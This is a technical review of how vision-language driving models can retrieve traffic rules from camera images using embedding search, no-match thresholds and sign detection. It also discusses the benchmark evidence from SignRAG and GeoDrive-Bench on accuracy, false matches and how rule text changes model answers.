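The sum runs over all the texts in the batch. Radford and colleagues also compute the same loss for each text against all the images, and average the two losses. The temperature t controls how much small differences in similarity affect the probabilities. It started at 0.07 and was adjusted during training. At 0.07, a text whose similarity to the image is 0.1 higher than another's is about four times as probable.

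Current models follow the same principle. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model that places text, images, video and audio in a single space, with 3,072 numbers per embedding. Some of its training examples include a "hard negative", a wrong answer chosen because it resembles the right one. For example, a yield sign could be the hard negative for a picture of a stop sign. The model can also combine an image and text into one embedding, so a query could include both a picture of a sign and the words "driving in Ohio".

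### Choosing the closest entries, or none

With embeddings for all entries stored in advance, the search computes the similarity between the query and each entry and keeps the k highest. This is top-k selection:

Rₖ(q) = the k entries e with the highest sim(q, e)

The best k depends on how the candidates are used after retrieval. Zhu and colleagues use k = 5 and let a language model choose among the candidates, since the correct sign may be among the five even if it isn't first. But more candidates also give the language model more chances to choose badly. Chang and Chen (2025), in *Zero-Shot Vehicle Model Recognition via Text-Based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used a similar method to identify ten new car models in 100 photographs. Accuracy was 39% with one candidate, 38% with three, 37% with five and 33% with seven. The first three figures differ by only one or two photographs, so they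 are weak evidence, but seven candidates out of a possible ten clearly didn't help. Another reason to keep k low for rule text is that each extra candidate adds a rule to the prompt that may not apply.

Top-k selection always returns k entries, however poor the match. For a junction with no sign it returns the rules for the k signs that the picture happens to resemble most. The system therefore needs a no-match threshold θ:

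returned rules = { e in Rₖ(q) : sim(q, e) ≥ θ }

If no entry reaches θ, the set is empty and the system adds no rule to the prompt.

Contrastive training doesn't determine a value for θ. The loss depends only on the differences between similarities. If every similarity in a batch rose by 0.1, the loss would stay the same, because the numerator and denominator of the fraction would grow by the same factor. Training therefore teaches the model which text fits an image best but does little to constrain the absolute score. Every training image also has a correct text in the batch, so the model never trains on images that match nothing. A score of 0.8 might indicate a strong match in one embedding model and an ordinary one in another. A designer has to set θ by measuring scores on images with and without known signs, and repeat this after changing the embedding model.

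Some systems measure distance instead of similarity. For embeddings scaled to length 1, the two measures are equivalent, because

‖q − e‖² = 2 − 2 sim(q, e)

A minimum similarity of 0.80 is then the same as a maximum distance of about 0.63. Zhu and colleagues propose such a distance limit to reject signs that are not in their knowledge base.

A designer could also add entries to the rule store that show advertising boards, shop signs and empty junctions, with no rule attached. If one of these were the closest match, the system would return nothing. The decision would then depend on a comparison, which is what contrastive training prepares the model for. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng et al., 2026) does something similar when it uses CLIP to score driving scenes during training. It compares each scene with descriptions of both a desired and an undesired outcome, because a single description gives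 a weak signal. It uses the scores as a reward and not for retrieval, so its results don't show whether the approach would work here.

### Image to reference picture

The most direct way to find a rule is to compare the camera image with the reference pictures and take the rule text attached to the most similar one. The search doesn't use the rule text, so lawyers can reword it without changing which entries are retrieved.

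Matching one photograph with another works well in general tests. Gemini Embedding 2 ranked a correct image first for 79.4% of queries in a collection of 200,000 images. These tests cover many kinds of objects. They measure how well a model finds an existing match, but not whether it detects that a match is missing.

This route can fail when two signs look alike but mean different things, such as speed limits of 50 and 80, or when the reference picture is a clean drawing and the real sign is dirty, tilted or in shadow. A single picture also doesn't show which of its features matter, so a photograph of a yield sign against a blue sky could match other things against a blue sky. Several reference pictures with different backgrounds make this less likely. Radford and colleagues use the same problem with single pictures to explain why CLIP, given only the names of the categories, did as well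 on average across 20 sets of images as a simple classifier given four labelled pictures per category.

### Image to rule text

If images and text share an embedding space, the system can compare the camera image directly with the rule text, without reference pictures. The store then needs only text, so someone could add a new rule by typing it.

Direct matching between images and text works well on ordinary captions. Gemini Embedding 2 picked the right caption for 97.4% of images in one standard test and 78.8% in another. But unlike a caption, a rule tells a driver what to do instead of describing what a picture shows. For example, "Give way to traffic on the road you are entering" doesn't mention the sign's triangular shape or red colour. Huang and colleagues point to a similar problem with "drive safely", which is too abstract to give a strong signal when compared with an image.

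Matching a picture even to the name of a sign can be difficult. CLIP was weak at recognising German traffic signs from their names alone. The problem may be more in how it links images to text than in its image embeddings, because a simple classifier trained on those embeddings with labelled pictures did well. It outperformed the same kind of classifier built on the strongest rival model by 14.7% on the German signs. This favours comparing pictures with pictures, although a trained classifier is not the same as a search for the nearest picture. CLIP is also five years old, and newer models may be better at recognising signs from their names.

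The wording of the stored text also affects the match. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP confused the senses of words such as "boxer", which can be a dog or an athlete, when the word stood alone. Placing each name in the phrase "A photo of a ..." raised accuracy on a large set of everyday images by 1.3 percentage points. "Yield" alone could refer to a harvest or an investment, so an entry could hold one sentence for the search, such as "a photo of a yield sign, a white triangle with a red border", and a separate rule text for the prompt. CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 76 tokens, so a full paragraph of traffic law wouldn't fit.

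### Image to description to text

The remaining method uses a VLM to describe the sign in the image before the search. The system then compares this description with the text in the knowledge base.

To build SignRAG's store, Zhu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash describe each sign in the Ohio manual. On the road, the same model describes the sign in the camera image and its position, for example to the left of the traffic light. A text embedding model then finds the five closest descriptions in the store. Finally, a language model receives the new sign's description along with the descriptions and codes of the five candidates, and returns the code that fits best.

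MILD retrieves actual rules in a similar way. One model turns ten seconds of video into a structured written summary, which becomes part of the text query to the knowledge base. The system condenses the retrieved rules into a short list of constraints for a second model, which writes the suggestion.

Writing a description first lets an engineer read the text to see why the search returned a particular sign. It also helps with things the embedding model has never encountered. In Chang and Chen's test, matching photographs directly with the names of the ten cars identified 21% correctly, compared with 37 to 39% for the description method with up to five candidates. The cars had all come out after 2023, so CLIP can't have learned their names. The test is therefore fair for new products but not for long-established objects such as stop signs. Chang and Chen also didn't try matching photographs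 with reference photographs.

A description can leave out the details needed to tell two objects apart. Chang and Chen's method confused a Mazda EZ6 with a Rolls-Royce Spectre, although the two cars don't look very similar. The descriptions of both cars mentioned narrow headlights, a simple grille and a smooth bonnet, but left out the trim and the texture of the air intake, which would have distinguished the cars. Similarly, "a red and white sign with writing" fits both a stop sign and a "wrong way" sign.

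The more serious weakness is that the search relies on the VLM's description even when the sign it describes isn't there. Suppose the VLM is given an image of the empty junction and outputs "a red octagonal sign with the word STOP". The system compares these words with the stored description of a stop sign and finds an almost perfect match. The no-match threshold can't catch this error, because the similarity is high and the image is no longer used. The instruction to describe the sign makes the error more likely, because it presupposes that there is one. Allowing the VLM to answer "no sign visible", and ending the search if it does, would help. The system could also compare the image with the reference picture of the sign that the description matched.

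Generating a description also takes time. SignRAG took an average of four seconds per sign, including about two and a half for the description, and its slowest run took 32 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 55 metres in four seconds. Zhu and colleagues consider the system impractical to use while driving and suggest using it to process recordings afterwards. Smaller models that run in the car could be faster.

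The complete design, which uses a camera image to find a rule that applies at that place, therefore combines parts that these works test separately. Zhu and colleagues identify signs from images but attach no rules to them. Wang and colleagues retrieve rules, but they search with text and say their paper doesn't address what happens when the search returns the wrong rule. CLIP and Gemini Embedding 2 provide the matching but have no rule store.

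### The whole street or just the sign

All three routes require choosing which part of the image to use. The simplest choice is the entire camera frame, but a sign usually takes up very little of it. *Think Before You Drive* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) mentions a traffic signal that shrinks to a few pixels. The paper's front camera images are 1,600 pixels wide, and the version of CLIP that performed best overall takes images 336 pixels wide. Shrinking the whole frame to that width would reduce a 40-pixel-wide sign to about eight pixels.

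The way a model forms its embedding may weaken the sign further. Gemini Embedding 2 divides its input into tokens, computes an embedding for each and takes the average. A simplified calculation shows what averaging can do. Suppose that the tokens covering the sign all have the embedding s and the rest of the street has the embedding b, with s and b of length 1 and at right angles. If the sign accounts for a share f of the tokens, the average is f·s + (1 − f)·b, and its similarity to the reference picture of the sign is

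f / √(f² + (1 − f)²)

The similarity is 0.01 when the sign fills 1% of the image, 0.11 at 10%, and 0.71 at 50%. The sign would have to fill 57% of the image to reach a threshold of 0.80. Real models do better because each token's embedding includes information from the other tokens, so a small but striking sign can influence the embedding of the whole image. These figures are inferred from the design, not measured from how real models treat small signs.

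A query that uses the whole frame will mostly find other streets that look the same. This can be misleading when searching for a rule, because two suburban junctions can look almost identical although only one has a stop sign. Similar scenes can be useful for other tasks, such as annotation. Liao and colleagues use cosine similarity to find the scenes most relevant to a new one in a store of 1,200 driving scenes. The retrieved scenes help a VLM write annotations for a dataset, which people check afterwards.

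The alternative is to cut out the sign and search with the crop. This requires a detector, a program that finds objects in an image and draws boxes around them. At a junction with no sign, a good detector finds nothing to crop, so no search runs and no rule enters the prompt. The detector then determines whether a sign is present, and engineers can test it separately from the rest of the system.

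Cropping means that some errors now come from the detector. If it misses a sign, no search runs, and the model has to answer from what it learned in training. If it puts a box around an advertisement, the search receives a picture that looks like a sign, and only the threshold can prevent a wrong match. A tight crop can also cut off a small plate below the sign that limits the rule to certain hours, and it no longer shows which lane or road the sign faces. It therefore makes sense to search with the crop but give the model the full frame when it answers.

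### One lookup from start to finish

The following example uses made-up embeddings with three numbers each. The store contains three entries, all valid in Ohio, and the system compares pictures with pictures. It uses k = 2 and a threshold of 0.80.

A car approaches a junction with a yield sign. The detector crops out the sign, and the embedding model turns the crop into (0.7, 0.1, 0.7). The reference picture of the yield sign has the embedding (0.6, 0.0, 0.8). The dot product of the two embeddings is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.0 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.98. Dividing by their lengths, about 0.995 and 1, gives a cosine similarity of about 0.98.

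The next junction has no sign, but the detector picks out a red advertising board, whose crop has the embedding (0.6, 0.3, −0.7). The table gives the similarities for both crops.

| Entry | Embedding | Yield sign | Advertising board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | (0.8, 0.6, 0.0) | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Yield sign | (0.6, 0.0, 0.8) | 0.98 | −0.21 |
| Speed limit | (0.0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.50 | −0.19 |

For the real sign, the two closest entries are the yield sign and the stop sign. The stop sign falls below the threshold of 0.80, so the system returns only the yield rule. For the advertising board, the closest entry is the stop sign, with a score of 0.68, so the system returns nothing. Without a threshold, or with one of 0.65, the model would have received the stop-sign rule at a junction that has no sign. A threshold of 0.99 would have rejected the real yield sign.

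At the first junction, the system then combines the full camera frame, the rule text and the question into one prompt. The text might read:

> The following Ohio rule for sign R1-2 (yield), version of 1 March 2026, may apply here: If a yield sign faces your lane, slow down and give way to traffic on the road you are entering. Stop if you need to. The rule does not apply if a police officer is directing traffic. First check whether the image shows this sign and whether it faces your lane. Then say what you should do.

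The prompt leaves out the similarity score because a model could easily treat 0.98 as a 98% probability that the sign is there. It presents the rule as one that may apply, and it puts the question about the sign before the question about the action. Someone who reviews the drive later can use the jurisdiction and date to find the exact entry.

At the second junction the system has no rule to add, so the designer has to decide what to put in the prompt instead. An empty result means only that nothing in the store was similar enough to the crop. This could happen because there is no sign, but also because nobody has entered a temporary sign or because a branch half covers a stop sign. Adding "There is no sign here" to the prompt could therefore mislead the model. It is safer not to mention the search and to ask what the image shows, with "no sign" and "can't tell" among the possible answers.

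## How often the match is right, and how it goes wrong

In the worked example, a threshold prevented an advertising board from being matched to the stop-sign rule, but the similarity scores were made up. Zhu and colleagues measured how often a real lookup system, SignRAG, finds the right entry. SignRAG stores no rule text, so their results cover the search and the choice among candidates, but not what a model does with a rule.

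### SignRAG on drawings and on the road

The first test used the same 303 drawings that the researchers had used to build the store. The second used 181 regulatory signs that a vehicle-mounted camera recorded along 72 miles of Ohio roads. The table shows the averages of five runs.

| Test pictures | Closest entry is right | Right entry is among the five | Final choice is right |
|---|---|---|---|
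| 303 reference drawings | 88.65% | 99.80% | 95.58% |
| 181 signs on the road | 63.44% | 96.45% | 82.45% |

The drawings are an easy test because each one is already the basis of an entry. Comparing the pictures directly would find the identical drawing every time, but SignRAG compares descriptions. In about 11% of cases, the new description of a drawing was closer to another sign's entry than to its own.

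Most errors on the road occurred when the language model chose the wrong entry from a list that included the right one. This happened for about 25 of the 181 signs (14%). For about six others (3.55%), the search left the right entry out of the five candidates.

The language model still helped a lot overall, because always taking the closest entry would have been right for only 63% of the signs. But it chooses from written descriptions without seeing the image, so it can't recover details they leave out. It may also have rejected the closest entry in some cases where that entry was correct. *Can Frontier LLMs Match Natively Multimodal Embeddings?* (2026) shows some image searches in which two embedding models ranked the right image first while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both failed, and others in which the language models were right and the embedding models were wrong. Giving a VLM the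 crop of the sign and the five reference pictures might recover some of the 25 signs, but SignRAG doesn't do this.

The road test covered only 181 signs of 20 types, leaving 283 of the 303 entries untested on the road. If the signs were an independent sample, the 95% interval around 82% accuracy would run from about 77 to 88%. Final accuracy varied only between 80.6 and 84.3% across the five runs, but the runs reused the same signs, so this range doesn't show how much the result depends on the route. Every image in this test contained a regulatory sign, so the accuracy figures don't cover junctions without one.

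### The comparison with direct prompting

Zhu and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and a GPT-5 model to identify the 303 drawings without any lookup. Both scored below 10%, and the researchers conclude that retrieval is necessary for a task with so many categories.

The low score may partly reflect the answer format. SignRAG's final output is an official code such as R2-1. If the direct prompt also asked for codes, a model could recognise a speed limit sign and still fail because it hadn't memorised Ohio's catalogue. GPT-4o did well on DriveQA's sign questions, where it chose from a few answers written in words.

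Codes can't explain every error, though. In examples from *Cross-domain Multi-step Thinking* (2024), GPT-4o had to name signs in words, and it mistook a sign for merging traffic for a pedestrian crossing sign and a sign ending a speed restriction for a speed limit sign.

A fairer comparison would put all 303 codes and descriptions into the direct prompt. This would show how much of SignRAG's advantage comes from having the catalogue and how much comes from searching it.

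### Recognisers trained on traffic signs

Training on signs has produced much higher accuracy than SignRAG achieved on the road, although the test images were different. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, compiled TS-1M, a collection of more than a million sign images from many countries in 454 categories. Before any training on signs, CLIP picked the right category name for 6.6% of the test images. After fine-tuning on TS-1M, it reached 95.3%, the best result among 19 models. The 6.6% score shows that a model can score below 10% even when it doesn't have to know sign codes, although CLIP is much older than the models Zhu and colleagues prompted.

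The researchers also varied the text that CLIP compares with the image. When they added a description of the typical scene and the traffic rule to each category name, the accuracy of a version fine-tuned on the names alone fell from 95.5% to 67.4%. A version whose training had included such descriptions scored 95.8%. Adding the rule to the text used for the search can therefore make matching much less accurate unless the embedding model was trained on similar text.

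To test how well the models transfer to new places, Zhao, Qi and colleagues retrained them for each of ten datasets, leaving out that dataset and, if it came from a single region, all other images from that region. CLIP averaged 93.5%. The list of categories stayed the same, so this tests performance on unfamiliar photographs, not on signs newly added to a store.

All these images are crops that show a sign from the list, so a recogniser could do very well on TS-1M and still assign a sign to every advertisement that a detector passed to it.

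### A search always finds something

At an empty junction, only a distance limit can stop the search from returning a rule. Zhu and colleagues support their proposed limit with a plot of two smoothed distance curves, one for regulatory signs and one for images outside the store's scope, which they describe as clearly separate. But curves that look separate can still overlap by a few per cent, and they give no error rates, so the plot doesn't show how many real signs a limit would reject or how many other images it would let through.

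*Which Dwarf Is This?* (Kargın, 2026) measured such errors on 1,691 photographs of 306 small bronze statues in the Polish city of Wrocław. Kargın searched for the most similar picture to each photograph, then repeated the search after removing every other picture of the same statue, so that no correct match remained. A similarity threshold that accepted 90% of the photographs when a correct match was available also accepted many when none was. The table gives the share of photographs that each embedding model accepted with no correct match available. The last column shows the results of a second test, which accepts a match only if the best statue scores higher than the second-best by a large enough margin.

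| Embedding model | Unknown statues accepted, similarity threshold | Unknown statues accepted, margin test |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 67.4% | 59.1% |
| SigLIP 2 | 43.8% | 27.7% |
| DINOv2 | 38.3% | 19.6% |
| DINOv3 | 21.6% | 7.7% |

When the right statue was in the store, the same models ranked it first for 83 to 94% of photographs. A model that is good at finding a match may therefore still fail to detect that there is none. The 90% also includes photographs matched to the wrong statue, so the number of correct answers is lower still.

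An unknown statue is harder to reject than an empty street because it looks a lot like the known ones. The nearest equivalent on the road is a sign that isn't in the store. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes this problem in an on-vehicle recogniser that knows 41 types of sign. The recogniser correctly labelled one unfamiliar direction board "unknown", but gave another unfamiliar sign a definite label with a confidence well above its threshold of 0.60. It is a trained classifier and doesn't search a store, but it also has to decide whether a sign is one it knows.

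The margin test improved all four models, but it can't replace the threshold. In the earlier example with three entries, the advertising board had a similarity of 0.68 to the stop sign and −0.19 to the next entry, a margin of 0.87. The real yield sign had a margin of 0.36. A margin test alone would have accepted the advertising board more readily than the sign, but the similarity threshold of 0.80 rejected the board. Using both tests would catch more errors but would also reject more real signs.

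*Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) calls a fixed similarity threshold "simple but brittle" because the best value changes with the matching model, the conditions and the people in the pictures. For signs, a designer would have to recheck the threshold for a new camera or a new country.

### When most frames have no sign

Even a small rate of false acceptance matters when most frames show no relevant sign. Suppose a car records 1,000 frames and a sign governs its lane in 100 of them. The system returns a rule for 90 of those 100 frames and wrongly returns one for 45 (5%) of the other 900. A third of the 135 rules therefore have no basis in the scene, even though the system is right about whether to return a rule in 94.5% of frames.

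In general, if p is the share of frames with a governing sign, t the share of those frames that get a rule, and f the share of the other frames that get one, then

share of rules without a basis = (1 − p)f / [pt + (1 − p)f]

With p = 0.1 and t = 0.9, f must be below about 0.5% for fewer than one rule in 20 to lack a basis. At 7.7%, the best rate in Kargın's table, 44% of the rules would lack one. Empty streets should be easier to reject than unknown statues, so the 44% is not a forecast for cars, but it illustrates how much even a small f can matter. With no threshold, every frame gets a rule and 90% of the rules have no basis.

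The 90 rules for real signs can also be wrong. If SignRAG's final accuracy on the road applied to them, about 16 would belong to a different sign, and only 74 of the 135 rules would be correct. The number of correct rules might be higher, since a threshold tends to remove the least certain matches. A wrong rule in the prompt also may not lead to a wrong action, because the model may ignore a rule that doesn't fit the image.

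The calculation changes if a detector crops out signs before the search. Suppose it finds all 100 signs and also picks out 20 other objects. These objects look like signs, so the threshold might accept as many as 40% of them. That gives eight baseless rules out of 98, or about 8%.

Errors in neighbouring frames aren't independent either. A camera that takes 15 frames a second records an advertising board 45 times if the board is in view for three seconds, so one board could account for all the baseless rules in the example. Requiring the same match in several frames in a row would remove brief errors, but not one that lasts three seconds.

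### Signs that differ in one detail

Many traffic signs differ only in a number, an arrow or a diagonal stripe, but such a detail can reverse the rule that applies. The sign that GPT-4o mistook for a speed limit actually lifts the limit.

Image embeddings can miss large differences as well as small ones. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched two big image collections for pairs with a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. *un²CLIP* (2025) uses a test built from such pairs, which covers nine kinds of difference that CLIP often misses, including written text, the number of objects and the direction in which something points. Direction would matter for telling a "no left turn" sign from a "no right turn" sign. The pairs were selected because CLIP failed on them, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens on the road. But a high threshold would not prevent these errors,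 since a limit of 0.80 or even 0.95 would accept both pictures.

Searching by description can still go wrong because text embeddings often miss numerical details. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 text-embedding models on such details. On average, they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If a store held separate entries for limits of 50 and 80, a text search might barely distinguish them. SignRAG avoids this by using a placeholder for the number.

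A larger text-embedding model may not solve the problem. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) used short phrases to search image captions and found that models of all sizes often missed the specific thing or event in the phrase. After training for this task, a model with 0.1 billion parameters outperformed one with 7 billion. Training a small model on descriptions of easily confused signs could therefore be more useful than using a larger one.

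A related error can occur when the search finds the right entry for the main sign, but a small plate below the sign changes what the rule requires. In the *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026) rule text for India, for instance, a bus-lane restriction with posted hours applies only during those hours. *SignEye* (2024) likewise warns that reading only the symbol on a combined sign, such as a speed limit with lane information, can lead to omissions and misunderstandings. Retrieving the main rule and asking the model to read the plate seems more practical than storing an entry for each combination, because the number of combinations grows quickly.

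### The right sign in the wrong country or lane

A lookup can identify a sign correctly and still return a rule that doesn't apply, for example when a sign looks the same in two countries but the rules differ. Zhao, Qi and colleagues merged signs with the same meaning from different countries into one category, and CLIP learned to recognise them across national designs. This makes CLIP good at recognising signs abroad, but it also means its similarity scores can't be expected to show which country's rule applies, so the system has to determine that from the car's location.

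Countries can differ in whether a rule exists at all. According to *GeoDrive-Bench*, India has no single nationwide speed limit for school zones, and drivers must follow the locally posted limit. A fixed school-zone limit taken from another country's rules would be an invented rule in India, even though the text is accurate in the country it comes from.

Removing all entries from other jurisdictions makes sense because a jurisdiction's laws apply only within its borders. If the store records individual signs and their positions, it is better to favour signs near the user than to exclude the rest. In Kargın's simulations, DINOv2 found the right statue for 93.4% of photographs without using location. Searching only the ten statues nearest the right one raised this to 96.2%. Searching all the statues but giving more weight to those near the user instead raised it to 98.7% when the user stood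 25 metres away. The weighting also uses exact distances, which may explain part of its advantage. The narrower search did less well partly because neighbouring statues were more easily confused than statues picked at random. Signs along the same road could be confused in the same way because the same types often repeat.

The other cause is a sign meant for a different lane. An exit lane, for example, may have its own speed limit, and the image of the sign alone doesn't show which lane it governs. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares two ways to decide. The simpler one assigns a sign to a lane if they are less than five metres apart. The other also requires the sign to lie inside an area drawn from the lanes. This extra check substantially raised precision, meaning that a smaller share of the signs marked as relevant belonged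 elsewhere. A rule lookup needs a similar step, because otherwise it could match the exit lane's sign to the correct rule but apply that limit to a car that is going straight on.

### Distance, glare and bad weather

The main difficulty with distant signs may be finding them. In TS-1M, fine-tuned CLIP recognised 93.1% of signs whose crops were smaller than 30 by 30 pixels, about two points below its overall accuracy. But its average accuracy per category fell from 90.8% overall to 85.8% on these small crops, which suggests that small crops are a bigger problem for the less common signs.

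These signs had already been cropped. A search that uses the whole frame can miss a distant sign. *ObjEmbed* (2026) gives examples in which Qwen3-VL-Embedding 8B, which produces one embedding for the entire image, missed small objects that a method with a separate embedding for each object found. The examples are hand-picked, so they don't provide an error rate.

A lookup as slow as SignRAG's makes distance harder to deal with. To retrieve the rule in time, the system must start searching while the sign is still far away and small in the image.

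In bad weather, the system may find nothing. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) tested a system on 39 speed-limit signs in construction zones. It made only one false detection and misread no speeds, but it recognised just 21 of the signs (53.85%). The researchers attribute the misses to poor visibility, such as rain at night and heavy fog. They designed the system to avoid false detections. In a rule lookup, this keeps baseless rules out of the prompt, but it also means that an empty result in fog is almost no evidence that there is no sign.

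Headlights also cause trouble. *Beyond Benchmarks* includes a scene in which oncoming lights were several orders of magnitude brighter than the dark sign next to them. Including night photographs in the store may help. When Kargın removed all pictures by the photographer who had taken the query photo, DINOv2 found the right statue 60% of the time if one picture of it remained and 92% if there were six or more. Some statues may be easier to recognise than others, but the gap is large enough to favour storing several reference pictures per sign.

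### Streets that look alike

Appearance can also mislead a search that compares whole street scenes. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *VLADriver-RAG* that two scenes with the same background may call for different driving if, for instance, the traffic light has changed. Their system retrieves earlier driving situations instead of rules. It first turns the camera images into a graph of the car, nearby vehicles, lanes, signs and signals. The links record how they relate, including whether something constrains the car or is merely present. An embedding model then searches a store of 800,000 situations for the ten with the most similar structure.

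The researchers tested the system on 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. The driving score combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions, and the success rate is the share of routes completed without a collision or other critical failure.

| What the system retrieves | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.14 | 66.56% |
| Situations that look similar | 86.65 | 67.21% |
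| Situations with a similar structure | 89.12 | 70.42% |

Retrieval by appearance raised the driving score by about 1.5 points, compared with 4 points for retrieval by structure, and changed the success rate by only one or two routes out of 220. Similar-looking situations therefore helped a little on average. Some of them may have been misleading, but the result doesn't show that visual similarity is misleading in general.

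Better matching may not explain the whole difference. The complete system also gives the planner a graph of the current scene, and without that graph the driving score fell to 88.23. If the version that searched by appearance also lacked the graph, the fair comparison for its score of 86.65 is 88.23, a gap of about 1.6 points instead of 2.5.

For rule lookup, a graph could keep the link between a sign and its lane, which is lost when the image is cropped to the sign. The perception software would then have to make that link correctly. If it attached a sign to the wrong lane, the system would again retrieve a rule that doesn't apply.

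## What the right rule, the wrong rule and the whole handbook do to the answer

A search that finds the right entry only puts the correct rule in the prompt. The model still has to compare the rule with the scene and draw the right conclusion. *GeoDrive-Bench*, from June 2026, tests this step separately by matching a rule to each question in advance, so the results show how well models use rule text when the search never fails.

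### Six countries and three prompts

The benchmark has 5,053 multiple-choice questions about driving scenes in China, India, Japan, Singapore, the UK and the US. Perception questions are about what is in the scene, prediction questions are about what road users will do next, and planning questions are about what the car should do. Region questions are about the traffic rules of the country in the picture, even if the picture doesn't show the rule. The prompts never name the country, and the rule text calls it "this country", so the model has to infer the country from number plates, signs and road markings.

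A large VLM wrote the questions from a description of each scene and a handbook of local rules with 20 sections per country. The researchers then replaced the local rule with the equivalent rule from each of the other five countries. They kept a question only if at least one replacement changed the right answer, so every remaining question depends on local law. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the answers, using instructions that gave 91% agreement with human experts on a sample, so some of the remaining answers may be wrong.

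Seven open models answered under three prompts. Under the direct prompt, the model must give only a letter. Under the reasoning prompt, it must identify the country, state that country's rule, describe the image and then answer. The rule-given prompt includes the relevant rule, and the model must find the part that matters, describe the image, apply the rule and answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

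| Model | Direct | Reasoning | Rule given |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 42.2 | 43.2 | 57.1 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 45.5 | 47.0 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.9 | 51.8 | 70.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.8 | 50.5 | 77.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 59.9 | 54.6 | 76.8 |
| Gemma3-12B | 60.1 | 58.5 | 72.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 61.0 | 57.4 | 77.2 |

Supplying the rule raised accuracy by 12 to 19 points over the direct prompt. The rule-given prompt also asks the model to work step by step, but the steps alone are unlikely to explain the gain, because the reasoning prompt has similar steps without the rule and lowered accuracy for five of the seven models.

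One likely reason is that the reasoning prompt makes the model write down a rule from memory and then base its answer on it, even if the rule is false. In a published example, InternVL3-8B correctly identified the country as the US but chose the wrong format for its school warning sign. It picked the yellow diamond that US roads use for most other hazards instead of the fluorescent yellow-green pentagon. Answers also had a limit of 512 tokens, so some of the longer ones may have ended before the model gave its answer letter.

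### Half of the gain comes from Japanese perception questions

The largest improvement was on perception questions from Japan, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 16.4% to 82.4% and InternVL3-8B from 17.6% to 95.8%. Japan's stop sign is a red inverted triangle, a shape that many other countries use for yield signs. Both models started below the roughly 25% that guessing among four options would score, so they must have favoured particular wrong answers, probably ones that would be right in other countries. These errors look like invented rules, which rule text can correct.

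The researchers also sorted by hand about 500 wrong answers from InternVL3-8B and a version of it that they had trained on the rules. In 84% of the original model's sampled errors in Japan and 77% in India, the model otherwise recognised the scene but did not apply the local rule. These errors occurred under the reasoning prompt, which is the most likely to elicit false rules.

About 495 questions, a tenth of the benchmark, are perception questions from Japan, judging by the published percentages. They account for about half of the overall gain for both Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. On perception questions from the other five countries, the correct rule made little difference or slightly reduced accuracy, which went from about 85 to 82% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 84 to 85% for InternVL3-8B and from 81 to 80% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Looking up the rule may therefore help much less when the car is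 in a country whose signs the model already knows.

Planning questions are the closest to an agent's choice of action. On these questions, the right rule raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points for Qwen3-VL-8B, 7 for Gemma3-12B and 5 for InternVL3-8B. Qwen2.5-VL-7B hardly improved, from about 73% to 73.5%, because gains in some countries offset losses in others.

The largest loss was in India, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B's planning score fell from 76.2% to 53.6% when it received the relevant rule. Judging from the percentages, this group has about 150 questions, so the drop is too large to be chance. Three other models also did worse on these questions with the rule, while the remaining three improved. The losses are consistent with the warning from Zhang, Sun and colleagues that added knowledge can make agents less faithful.

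A poor match between the rule text and the answer key could explain some of the loss. The benchmark's handbook allows drivers in India to turn left at a red light unless a sign or signal forbids it, but the list of scenarios used to find scenes requires them to wait unless one allows the turn. The list also gives a national limit of 25 km/h for school zones, while one section of the handbook gives no single figure. However, Gemma3-12B, InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B all scored about 80% or more on the Indian planning questions with the rule in the prompt. Most of the answer key must then agree with the rules, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B probably misapplied text that other models could use.

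### Answering from the rule without the picture

The researchers also removed the images. The table compares accuracy with the image, the rule, both or neither.

| Model | Neither | Image only | Rule only | Image and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 40.5 | 42.2 | 57.3 | 57.1 |
| Gemma3-12B | 45.5 | 60.1 | 66.4 | 72.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 48.5 | 61.0 | 65.5 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.2 | 58.8 | 64.6 | 77.7 |

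All four models did better with the rule and no picture than with the picture and no rule. Adding the picture to the rule made no difference for LLaVA-1.6-7B but raised the other three models' scores by between 6 and 13 points, so those three used the picture. Even so, part of the improvement from rule text may come from reading the answer directly from the rule.

The benchmark makes this easier because the researchers kept only questions where a different rule would change the answer, so the correct rule often separates the right option from the others. For example, if a question asks for the standard colour of private number plates and the rule gives the colour, the model doesn't need the picture.

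The choice of rule can also reveal what is in the picture. Someone who knows the scene and selects the section on stop signs has told the model that a stop sign is probably relevant. In a working system, the search would have to get this information from the image, and could get it wrong. The scores with a rule therefore depend partly on information that a real lookup would still have to find.

Blurring the images lowered scores much less than removing them. A blur that made sign text and lane markings harder to read reduced the scores of Gemma3-12B, InternVL3-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B by only two or three points, with or without the rule. The models seem to have relied mostly on the general layout of the scene. An agent that has to distinguish a speed limit of 50 from one of 80 can't rely mostly on layout, so the benchmark may overstate how far rule text would suffice on the road.

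Every question in the benchmark also has an applicable rule, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can recognize a junction where no rule is on display. The no-image scores show that models will choose an answer from rule text without seeing a scene. In those runs, the prompt still asked them to describe what they observed in the image.

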